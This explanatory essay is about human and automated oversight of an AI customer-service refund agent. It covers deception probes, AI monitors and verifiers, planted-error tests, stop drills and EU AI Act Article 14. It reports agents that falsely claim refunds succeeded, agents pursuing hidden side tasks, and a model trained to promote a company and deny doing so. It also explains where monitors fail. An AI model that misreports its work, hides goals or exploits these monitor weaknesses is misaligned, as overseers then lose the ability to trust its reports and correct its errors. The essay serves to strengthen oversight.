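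A trace is a mediated channel, but it can still be useful as one-sided evidence. If the overseer finds a failure described in it, she has good reason to open the ledger, but a trace in which everything sounds fine is no reason to skip a check she would otherwise have made.

### Activation probes

A language model converts each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognize patterns in activations that accompany, for instance, a false statement. The model doesn't compose its activations the way it composes a sentence, so a probe might detect a falsehood that the model has worded convincingly.

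Researchers often evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the AgentDecept benchmark, tried probes on runs by Google's Gemini models. They replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model whose activations anyone can read, so their probe measured how that model processed the text rather than what happened inside Gemini. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 on outright false statements.

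That score is close to perfect, but an overseer also has to choose how sensitive the probe should be. Zhang and colleagues set its false-alarm rate per turn, where a turn is one step of the agent's work, and the runs in their benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 2 percent would flag

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

of all honest runs at least once. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for each setting:

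| False alarms per turn | Runs with false statements that the probe caught | Honest runs flagged over 16 turns, if turns are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | about 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | about 28% |
| 5% | 100% | about 56% |

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a manageable number of alarms. For 1,000 honest runs of this length, the middle setting would produce about 280 false alarms, which would take more than nine hours to check at two minutes each. The real number is probably lower, because turns within a run resemble one another, so false alarms are likely to cluster in the same runs, and because a simple refund may take only five turns.

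The sample was also small, with only 37 runs containing a false statement, so 56.8 percent is 21 runs. An AI judge assigned the labels. When Zhang and colleagues added probes for omissions and evasive wording, the combined detector caught 35.9 percent at the 2 percent setting.

Probes do better in a larger study. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of about 163,000 transcripts to train probes that read the activations of the agents' own models. Some of the agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions.

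These differences are small, but the probes cost far less to run. They also did well when few false alarms were allowed. With both detectors set to flag 1 percent of innocent steps, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the AI monitor. The study could not fairly compare the probes with leading commercial models used as monitors, because the providers blocked many of the requests.

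Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real use and that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs. If the shop's agent mistakenly believes that a refund went through and reports it, a probe for falsehoods cannot detect the error, but the ledger still shows that the payment is missing.

A probe's findings can also depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials in conversations with business customers. It flagged 2 percent of the denials to users of the free version, to whom the model had not learned to promote the company. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. Probing an agent before deployment could therefore miss a problem that appears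 only with certain customers.

Few shops could run a probe themselves, because it requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't give customers. The shop would have to rely on the developer to run the probe and report the results.

### AI monitors that read the agent's account

An AI monitor is an AI system that reviews another AI's behavior and flags problems. The simplest version is a language model that reads the transcript and judges whether the other AI succeeded.

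Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs, with five different sets of instructions. Some instructions required the judge to work through a checklist or go through the conversation turn by turn. The best score at telling false successes from real ones was 0.64 AUROC, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification, which even the agent did not have, did not help.

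The judges gave too much weight to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended with a claim of success than for runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of whether the run had failed. An overseer who relied on such a judge would spend her time on failures that the agent had already admitted.

Removing the confident language did not solve the problem. In the AppWorld runs, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, the best score was 0.54. The judges treated a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up. One judge did worse when Advani told it that looking things up cannot complete a task that requires a change.

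Most of these judges are one or two generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models. But a better model would not have solved the problem in *Catching One in Five*, where an ordering agent had an AI judge and an automatic gate that was supposed to report failed conversations. The gate reported none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

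In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described trouble with the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the scoring form had only three categories, "intent", "brand voice" and "personalization", and the judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes had any effect.

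This was one product from a small company, whose employees wrote the paper, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the wiring fault could happen anywhere and is easy to check for. The overseer at the shop can ask what happens after the monitor writes "possible double refund", and whether a person ever sees it.

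A monitor that reports nothing also gives her no way to estimate the number of errors. Even if she knew that it caught one error in five and multiplied its count by five, her estimate would be zero however many errors there were.

### Simple classifiers

Advani also trained much simpler programs, which count words, word pairs or types of action and learn which counts correlate with false success. These programs reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the customer-service runs and 0.95 on AppWorld. They took about a thousandth of a second per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

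When it flagged 5 percent of the customer-service runs, a classifier found 51 percent of the false successes, and 72 percent of its flags were right. The best judge found 6 percent at the same rate. This comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half the runs in its sample were false successes, so flagging 5 percent could find at most about a tenth of them. The classifier's figures imply that only about 7 percent of its runs were false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the better comparison.

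The classifier's own figures may also be too high for a new shop. They are better than an AUROC of 0.83 would suggest, and probably come from an easier test in which the classifier had trained on other runs of the same tasks. When Advani trained a classifier on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69 or below. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the AUROC recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

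The shop can get some of its labels from read-back, since every refund missing from the ledger is a labelled false success. But a classifier trained only on those will mostly learn to find errors that the ledger already reveals. To find other errors, such as a refund for a customer who wanted a new kettle, it needs examples from cases a person has investigated.

A classifier that reads messages still depends on the agent's wording. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifiers and the judges changed their verdicts in about 20 to 25 percent of cases. Advani therefore recommends using classifiers to sort cases before a person looks at them, not to make the decision.

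### AI monitors that look at the evidence

Newer AI monitors do much better, and the main change is in what they read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes one from Microsoft Research that checks agents as they work on websites. The monitor first writes a list of requirements from the task alone, so that the agent's conduct can't influence the list. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each requirement. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the monitor goes by the screenshot. It also checks separately for things nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the cart.

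This verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. It wrongly accepted between 1 and 8 percent of failed runs, compared with at least 22 percent for one older verifier and at least 45 percent for another. The older verifiers usually run on weaker models, which may explain part of the difference. An expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to design the newer one, so a shop shouldn't expect the same results from a prompt somebody wrote in an afternoon.

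Screenshots show only the pages the agent visited. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier inspect the computer directly after the agent has finished. The verifier can open files, query databases and take its own screenshots. It can use the agent's message that the task is complete to decide where to look, but never counts that message as proof. If the evidence is insufficient, the verifier can decline to give a verdict.

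| Test environment | Failed runs that a judge wrongly accepted from the evidence it was given | Failed runs that VeriCUA wrongly accepted | Runs that VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop computer) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |

The judge, the verifier and the agent all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so the improvement can't come from a more capable model. Part of it comes from caution, because the study counts an undecided run as a rejection. The rest must come from gathering and weighing evidence differently. With better evidence, an AI monitor can evidently catch many errors by an agent running on the same model.

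The remaining errors may be harder to remove. A verifier that runs on the agent's model could misread the same ambiguous email as the agent did. Adding more AI monitors may not help much, judging by the study of scientific reviews. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for pairs of human reviewers. If AI reviewers notice the same things, they probably overlook the same things too. An AI and a human reviewer overlapped only 5.1 percent of the time, which suggests that pairing an AI with a human is better than pairing two AIs.

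A monitor can also work from a record that another program has made. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge checks whether agents have read the files they claim to have read. The judge receives the agent's report and a measured list of the files whose contents reached the agent, so it doesn't have to guess from the agent's tone. Similarly, the shop's monitor could receive the mail server's copy of the customer's email, the ledger entry and the agent's report, and answer the narrow question of whether this customer got what she asked for.

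### A rule for dividing the work

Machines should select the cases that people review, and people should decide those cases using evidence that the overseen AI did not write. People should also review a random sample to find cases that the machines miss.

How much a person has to do depends first on whether the shop can reverse an action and whether a program can check it:

| | A record can settle whether it was right | Someone has to judge |
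|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | A new delivery address, days before the parcel leaves. A program compares it with the customer's account, and a person sees only the mismatches. | A €5 voucher for a late delivery. The agent decides, and a person looks at samples. |
| **Hard to reverse** | A €400 refund for a returned item. The payment service holds it until a program has found the warehouse's record of the return. | A €400 refund for damage, with a blurred photograph. A person decides before the money leaves. |

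How the shop divides requests among these groups depends on how many it receives. If 200 a day fall into the last group, one overseer can't decide them all carefully, and she will soon be clicking through them without reading closely. The shop should therefore send her fewer. It can raise the amount above which she must approve a refund, and accept more wrong payments below it. It can also move cases into another group, for instance by asking customers to send back damaged goods so that the warehouse has a record.

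The machine that selects cases for human review should not share the agent's faults. Neither the agent nor any program that depends on its code or on data it can edit should therefore be able to remove a case from the list. The agent may add cases, for example by reporting that it is unsure about a photograph. Such reports are useful, and at worst they lead to an unnecessary review. Letting the agent draw attention to cases, while giving it no means of diverting attention from them, settles much of the dispute over how far the overseen AI should influence what people look at.

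If a verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with one another, it could reasonably decide small refunds itself to save time. The shop already does something similar in many cases, since it approves every request that no machine selects for human review. With large refunds, the difference between human and machine mistakes matters more. A tired overseer may wrongly approve one doctored photograph, but a verifier that accepts it will probably accept every similar one, and customers who discover this can exploit it repeatedly.

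### Fifty reviews in a day of 1,000 requests

Suppose the shop's requests end in false success at the same rate as in Advani's figures, or about 70 a day. Fifty reviews chosen at random would find three or four of them. If the classifier chose the 50 and performed as well as in Advani's test, 36 of them would be false successes, about ten times as many. An overseer who refused to use the classifier would leave far more customers without their money.

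But if all 50 reviews went to the classifier's choices, she would never see the other 34. They might have something in common, such as a foreign language or a type of voucher, and she would have no way to find out. She should therefore split the reviews:

| How the case gets to her | What it might be | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule for actions that are hard to reverse | A refund of more than €150, still on hold | 10 |
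| A program that compares the agent's claims with the ledger | "€49 refunded", with no ledger entry | 15 |
| An AI monitor or classifier | A refund for a customer whose email asks for a new kettle | 15 |
| A random draw from all other requests | Anything | 10 |

These numbers are a starting point, and the shop should change them as it learns where its errors are. A program compares all 1,000 requests with the ledger before she starts, so most of the work takes none of her time. If possible, the monitor in the third row should run on a model from a different company than the agent's. It should read the customer's email and the ledger before the agent's report.

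The random cases deserve the most care. She should decide them from the customer's email and the ledger before she looks at what the agent did. At six minutes for each of the 10 random cases and two for each of the 40 others, the day's reviews take 140 minutes. The random cases should come from the mail server's list of incoming emails, because a request that the agent overlooked entirely would appear in neither its reports nor the ledger.

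Reviewing ten random cases a day can't catch many errors, but it lets her estimate how many the other methods miss. Suppose they leave 20 wrong requests among the remaining 960 each day. She will find about one every five days in her random sample. After 30 days, she has reviewed 300 random cases and found about six errors. That rate, 6/300, multiplied by 960 gives an estimate of 19 missed errors a day, close to the actual 20. If she had found none, the true number would probably be below 10 a day. She could not have worked out either figure by counting the monitor's flags.

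She can also use errors from the random draw to improve the selection. If three of the six involved gift vouchers, she can write a rule that sends her every large voucher, or give the classifier more examples of them.

The 15 places for mismatches with the ledger are meant for an ordinary day. If the program finds 60 mismatches before ten o'clock, that suggests a common cause. The overseer should stop the agent and look for that cause, rather than spend the day working through mismatches while the agent adds more.

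## Testing whether the oversight works, and what the law requires

The shop now has a feed from the ledger, a stop button, a screen for reviewing cases and a rule for choosing them, but the overseer may still miss wrong refunds among the cases she reviews. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that a poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

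The shop can test its oversight by causing small, harmless failures and recording what people do. Someone other than the overseer has to run most of these tests, because otherwise she would know they were coming.

| Test | What the tester does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Mixes cases with a known error into her reviews | How many she catches, and how many sound cases she flags |
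| Lost feed | Freezes the data on her screen | Minutes until somebody notices |
| Stop drill | Starts a harmless fault without warning | Time until the agent stops, and what keeps running |
| Summary check | Compares the agent's summaries with the records | False statements and omissions |
| Review log | Records how long she takes and how often she overrules the agent | Whether she works the same way when nobody is testing her |

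### Planting known errors

Many airports routinely plant fake threats in their baggage screening. Software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of 1 to 4 percent of the bags that security officers inspect. When an officer presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image.

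In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. Officers who found more of the fictional threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Planted errors therefore measure a real ability. But officers found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than with the planted images, so a high score on planted errors probably overstates how many real ones a person would catch.

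The shop's tester could take an old case in which the agent refunded a customer who wanted a new kettle, change the names and order number, and add it to the overseer's list. The planted refund must exist only on her screen, so that approving it sends no money. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends a similar "forced error" mode in its guide to human oversight, but only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. If the shop can't separate its planted cases from the payment service, it should run the test on a copy of the system.

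The planted errors should resemble the ones the shop fears, including wrongly refused refunds and errors that the nightly program also misses. They also need to be hard enough to find. Once officers find close to 90 percent of the images, Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy ones, because the test no longer distinguishes good officers from very good ones.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

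Suppose the overseer reviews 400 prepared cases over eight days. Forty contain an error, and a second employee has confirmed that the other 360 are sound. The overseer catches 26 of the 40 errors, a hit rate of 65 percent. She also flags 18 of the 360 sound cases, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since an overseer could catch every error by flagging every case. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates the overseer's sensitivity (how well she can tell errors from sound cases) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error on a given amount of evidence).

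The usual model assumes that each case gives her some degree of suspicion. Sound cases produce a bell curve of suspicion, and wrong cases produce a second bell curve of the same width, further towards the suspicious end. She flags every case above a certain threshold. The measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

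d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies on each side of its peak. The overseer's result is

d′ = z(0.65) − z(0.05) = 0.39 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.0.

A d′ of 0 would mean that she can't tell errors from sound cases at all.

She then reviews another 400 similar cases, but sees only the agent's summary of each. She catches 16 of 40 errors, or 40 percent, and again flags 5 percent of the sound cases. Her d′ falls to −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4. In this example, access to the records lets her catch ten more of the 40 errors without raising more false alarms.

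She could also catch more errors by lowering her threshold. If her d′ stays at 2.0 and she accepts a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the model predicts a hit rate of 88 percent:

| What she sees, and how readily she flags | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, flags cautiously | 65% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Records, flags readily | 88% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Agent's summary alone, flags cautiously | 40% | 5% | 1.4 |

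A manager who tells her to be more suspicious may therefore get more hits, but she will flag 72 of the 360 sound cases instead of 18. Better evidence can raise the hit rate without making her flag more sound cases. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked data that an AI had extracted. What the researchers told people beforehand and how they presented the data during the check both had a significant effect on how well people detected errors.

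With only 40 planted errors, a result of 26 caught is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent. Even if the false-alarm rate were exactly 5 percent, d′ could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4. The gap of 25 percentage points between the records and the summary could be as small as 3 points or as large as 44. To know the hit rate to within 5 points either way, the shop would need about 350 planted errors, or 70 working days at five a day. This test can reveal a serious weakness, but it can't show whether a rise from 60 percent last month to 65 percent this month is a real improvement.

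People are also more likely to miss errors that are rare, and only a twentieth of the shop's real requests were wrong, compared with a tenth of the test cases. Airports plant images partly to counter this effect. The shop could likewise keep a few planted errors in the overseer's daily list after the test.

Some faults have no agreed right answer to test against. The agent may refuse refunds to Portuguese-speaking customers twice as often as to others, even though each refusal looks reasonable on its own. Langer and colleagues point out that people can apply signal detection to unfairness only after choosing a standard of fairness. The shop would have to decide which differences between groups count as errors, and then plant batches of cases rather than single ones.

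### Freezing the feed

In the next test, the tester freezes the feed from the payment ledger, so the screen keeps showing the last figures. This is a better test than blanking the screen, since anyone would notice a blank screen. The FirstEnergy operators in Ohio had screens that looked normal after their alarms had stopped without warning.

The time stamp should turn red after five minutes. The tester notes when somebody sees it, whom that person tells, and whether anyone then opens the ledger directly. Meanwhile, the tester watches the real ledger and ends the test after half an hour, or at once if something goes wrong. About 21 requests arrive in half an hour. If nobody has noticed the red time stamp by the end of the test, the warning needs to be more noticeable, for example a message to the overseer's phone.

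The tester should repeat this with the AI monitor and the nightly comparison program.

### Running a stop drill

In a stop drill, the tester triggers a series of obviously wrong refunds to an account the shop owns. The overseer doesn't know when the drill will happen. The tester measures the time from the first wrong refund until no new ones appear in the ledger, which includes the time the overseer takes to notice the problem, decide to act and press the button.

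Suppose five drills take 80, 95, 100, 110 and 300 seconds. A 120-second hold would prevent all the losses in four of the drills, but in the slowest one, 36 wrong refunds would still go out at the earlier pace of one every 5 seconds. The shop would miss this if it looked only at the average, 137 seconds. It should find out why the slow drill took so long. Perhaps the overseer was at lunch and her replacement had no login.

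The drill should continue after the agent stops. The tester plants a few half-finished requests beforehand and checks whether they appear on the overseer's list of open cases. The tester also checks whether the stop covers delayed actions, such as a refund that the agent scheduled for the next morning. AESIA recommends that a system have a way to deactivate it immediately and a plan for restoring the work it was doing. The shop can test that plan by having its staff process the urgent cases by hand for an hour.

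### Comparing the agent's summaries with the records

The nightly program compares individual refunds with the ledger. A test of the summaries checks whether the overseer would have learned what she needed to know by reading them.

The tester picks ten days at random. Before reading the agent's summaries for those days, the tester uses the ledger, the gateway log and the mail server to list everything the summaries should mention, such as failed refunds, double payments and complaints. If the records contain 60 such events and the summaries mention 45, the agent has left out a quarter of them. The tester counts false statements separately.

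The shop should repeat this test whenever the vendor changes the agent's model or instructions.

### Review times and override rates

The review log records how the overseer works on ordinary days. It can show, for example, that the overseer took four seconds to decide a case containing a long email and two photographs, which is too little time to have read it. A long review time is weaker evidence of care, because the overseer may have been struggling with a confusing screen.

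An override rate, the share of cases in which the overseer overrules the agent, also needs something to compare it with. Let *e* be the share of cases that are wrong, *H* her hit rate and *F* her false-alarm rate. She should then overrule the agent in a share of cases equal to

*e* × *H* + (1 − *e*) × *F*.

If 5 percent of randomly drawn cases are wrong and she works as she did in the test, this comes to

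0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

If she overrules only 2 percent, the agent may have improved, or she may have become less careful. Planting a few new errors would show which is more likely.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy authority, cites an external audit of police decisions in Spain. The audit found that officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS says this could reflect trust in the tool, but it raises the question of how much the officers were judging for themselves.

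People may also lack the freedom to disagree with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In such an office, a low override rate reflects pressure from managers more than the algorithm's accuracy or the advisers' judgment.

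### Surveillance, and learning the test

These tests record an employee's mistakes and working speed in detail, and employers can use that record against the employee. Under EU rules, airport officers who score below a threshold on planted images have to take extra training, and some airports reward or penalize officers according to their scores.

Buser and colleagues show how much data it takes to do this fairly. They measure reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per officer over a half-year, and reaching 0.9 took an average of 481. In the last half-year of the study, when scores were high and therefore close together, no officer had seen enough images to reach 0.9.

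Those numbers won't apply exactly to refunds, but they suggest that 40 planted errors are far too few to justify disciplining anyone. The shop can still use the errors to find problems with its screen or the overseer's workload. The EDPS warns against turning the overseer into a scapegoat. If she misses a warning, the shop should ask why there were so many warnings and whether the procedures covered what to do. Staff should know that tests take place, what the shop records and who sees the results, even if they don't know the dates.

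People can also learn to recognize the test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 airport officers inspect images that their colleagues had rated for signs that they were artificial. About one in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Officers found badly aligned threats more easily, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without these flaws, the share of missed images at the airport would have risen from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

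At the shop, a planted case might stand out because the customer has no earlier orders or the amount is always a round number. The tester should build cases from real errors and replace them regularly. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10 percent of its images a year, but scores rose, and the researchers could not tell whether officers had become better at the job or more familiar with the images.

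Covert tests use the real process, so they test the agent, the monitor and the selection of cases as well as the overseer. For example, a friend of the shop's owner could order a kettle, receive it intact and claim a refund for damage with a photograph taken from the internet. Covert tests also guard against the risk that an overseer could flag a strange refund, learn that it isn't a test, and approve it. Buser and colleagues note a similar risk with officers who see threats only in planted images. These officers may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the software planted nothing.

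### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that only handles refunds probably falls outside this category. If the shop also let it judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the rules could apply.

*Article 14*, as presented on the European Commission's page, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to put in place.

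Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The shop could try to provide each ability through the agent or outside it:

| Ability in paragraph 4 | Through the agent | Outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The agent's daily summary | The ledger and the gateway log |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | A warning in the chat window | Results from planted errors |
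| (c) Interpret its output correctly | The agent's explanation | The agent's claim beside the ledger entry |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A message asking the agent to correct a refund | Her own login at the payment service |
| (e) Intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | "Stop" in the chat window | Cancelling the agent's credentials |

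These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Does the law require a direct channel?

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it does not mention records that the AI cannot write or a way to stop the AI without its cooperation. The US nuclear regulator's policy, by comparison, calls for displays and controls that are independent of the safety computer and different from it in design.

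There is still a good argument that the standard sometimes requires a direct channel. An overseer can't detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" if her only source of information is an agent that reports failed refunds as successful. The wording on stopping the system supports the argument more strongly, because it describes a procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt". It is hard to see how a chat message fits that description if the agent can misread it or leave it until it has finished its queue.

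The opposing argument is that lawmakers left the method open on purpose. The law covers systems as different as a medical scanner and a program that ranks job applicants, and it requires only measures that suit the risk. When a high-risk system only suggests a decision, a person may be able to judge the suggestion from the original documents, without a gateway or separate log. On this reading, a provider could comply by building a dashboard into its own product, if the people using it can catch the errors that matter.

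This second reading fits the wording better. Article 14 requires a result, and a direct channel is often the most dependable way to achieve it. The article comes closest to requiring independence for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but their evidence need not come from outside the system. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

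A standard based on results requires someone to measure them. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of doing so. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. This takes little effort but does not show that either works. The auditor could instead run a study in which overseers have to find errors and intervene. A study gives evidence of whether the oversight works, but it takes time and expertise, and its results may not apply to another company. The researchers suggest combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist leaves doubt.

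The staff time that testing takes is a serious concern for a small company. The 400-case test takes the overseer more than 13 hours at two minutes a case, and somebody has to prepare the cases. A stop drill takes minutes, though, and it would expose a stop button that only sends the agent a message, a flaw that someone using a checklist could easily miss.

### What the European and Spanish guidance adds

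Neither the EDPS paper nor the Spanish guide settles the legal question, because the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation and AESIA's guide is not binding. Both are more useful as advice about what effective oversight involves.

EDPS draws on four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The overseer must have a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. A direct channel helps with the first two but can't supply the others. EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead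 of fairness. An employee at the shop whose bonus depends on keeping refunds low may notice a wrongly paid refund sooner than a wrongly refused one.

The paper also questions the value of explanations. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, those who received a wrong antidepressant recommendation with a simple explanation chose the right treatment less often. The EDPS still recommends making decisions explainable.

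AESIA's guide relies more on what the system reports about itself. In its examples, an insulin pump and a welfare system explain their decisions in natural language, which the overseer would receive through a mediated channel. But the guide also recommends logging what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did, which would let a company calculate how often people override the system.

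For high-risk systems, the guide usually recommends that a person validate every action, "even if the volume of actions is high". One overseer with 1,000 requests a day would have to click through cases she had no time to read. The EDPS accepts that reviewing a sample is sometimes the only practical method, but adds that sampling often finds harm only after it has happened and does not protect people whose cases are not selected. The sample should therefore cover different groups of customers and include more of the risky cases.

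More detailed standards may narrow these differences. In December 2025, AESIA pointed to a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still under development.

### A stricter rule for moving machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets more specific requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse vehicles. Where relevant, the machine must have a function that lets a supervisor monitor it remotely. This function must give her a full and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert her to dangerous situations. She can stop or restart the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position, but only when she can see its working area directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

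This rule still doesn't require a direct channel as defined here, because the information can come from the machine and "indirectly" can mean through a camera mounted on it. But the rule specifies what the supervisor must see and makes the machine's operation depend on the supervision. The shop could copy the second part by having the gateway block refunds whenever the ledger feed to the overseer's screen is more than ten minutes old. An unnoticed failure of the feed would then delay refunds instead of leaving the agent unsupervised.

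The comparison has limits because a supervisor can see that a vehicle is about to hit a shelf, but a wrong refund looks the same as a correct one.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a rule making people responsible for catching an algorithm's harmful decisions protects nobody if they can't do so reliably. The rule also reassures officials and the public that even a flawed algorithm is safe to use. An agency can then adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject, and avoid accountability for the harm. Green writes about governments, but a company could do the same. The shop might justify buying a cheaper agent that makes twice as many mistakes by saying that "a person checks the refunds".

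EDPS describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. EDPS concludes that oversight should complement a well-tested system and cannot make up for a defective one. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat oversight as one layer of risk management that cannot address every risk.

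Another reply is that the failures Green describes often have causes that an organization can correct. The Polish advisers had too many cases and managers who opposed changes, so their record does not show what advisers with time and authority would have done. An organization can try to meet Sterz's four conditions before concluding that people can't do the job. But this reply depends on evidence that the fixes work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

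Planted errors can supply some of that evidence. If the shop knows that its overseer misses 35 percent of the errors she reviews, it has less excuse for relying on her to make a bad agent safe. But an organization that gets a poor result could keep it to itself. EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organizations justify their use of automated decisions in detailed reports and disclose how well human oversight performed in tests. Article 14 doesn't require organizations to disclose those results, so a customer who hears that a person oversees the agent has no right under that article to know how many errors the person catches.
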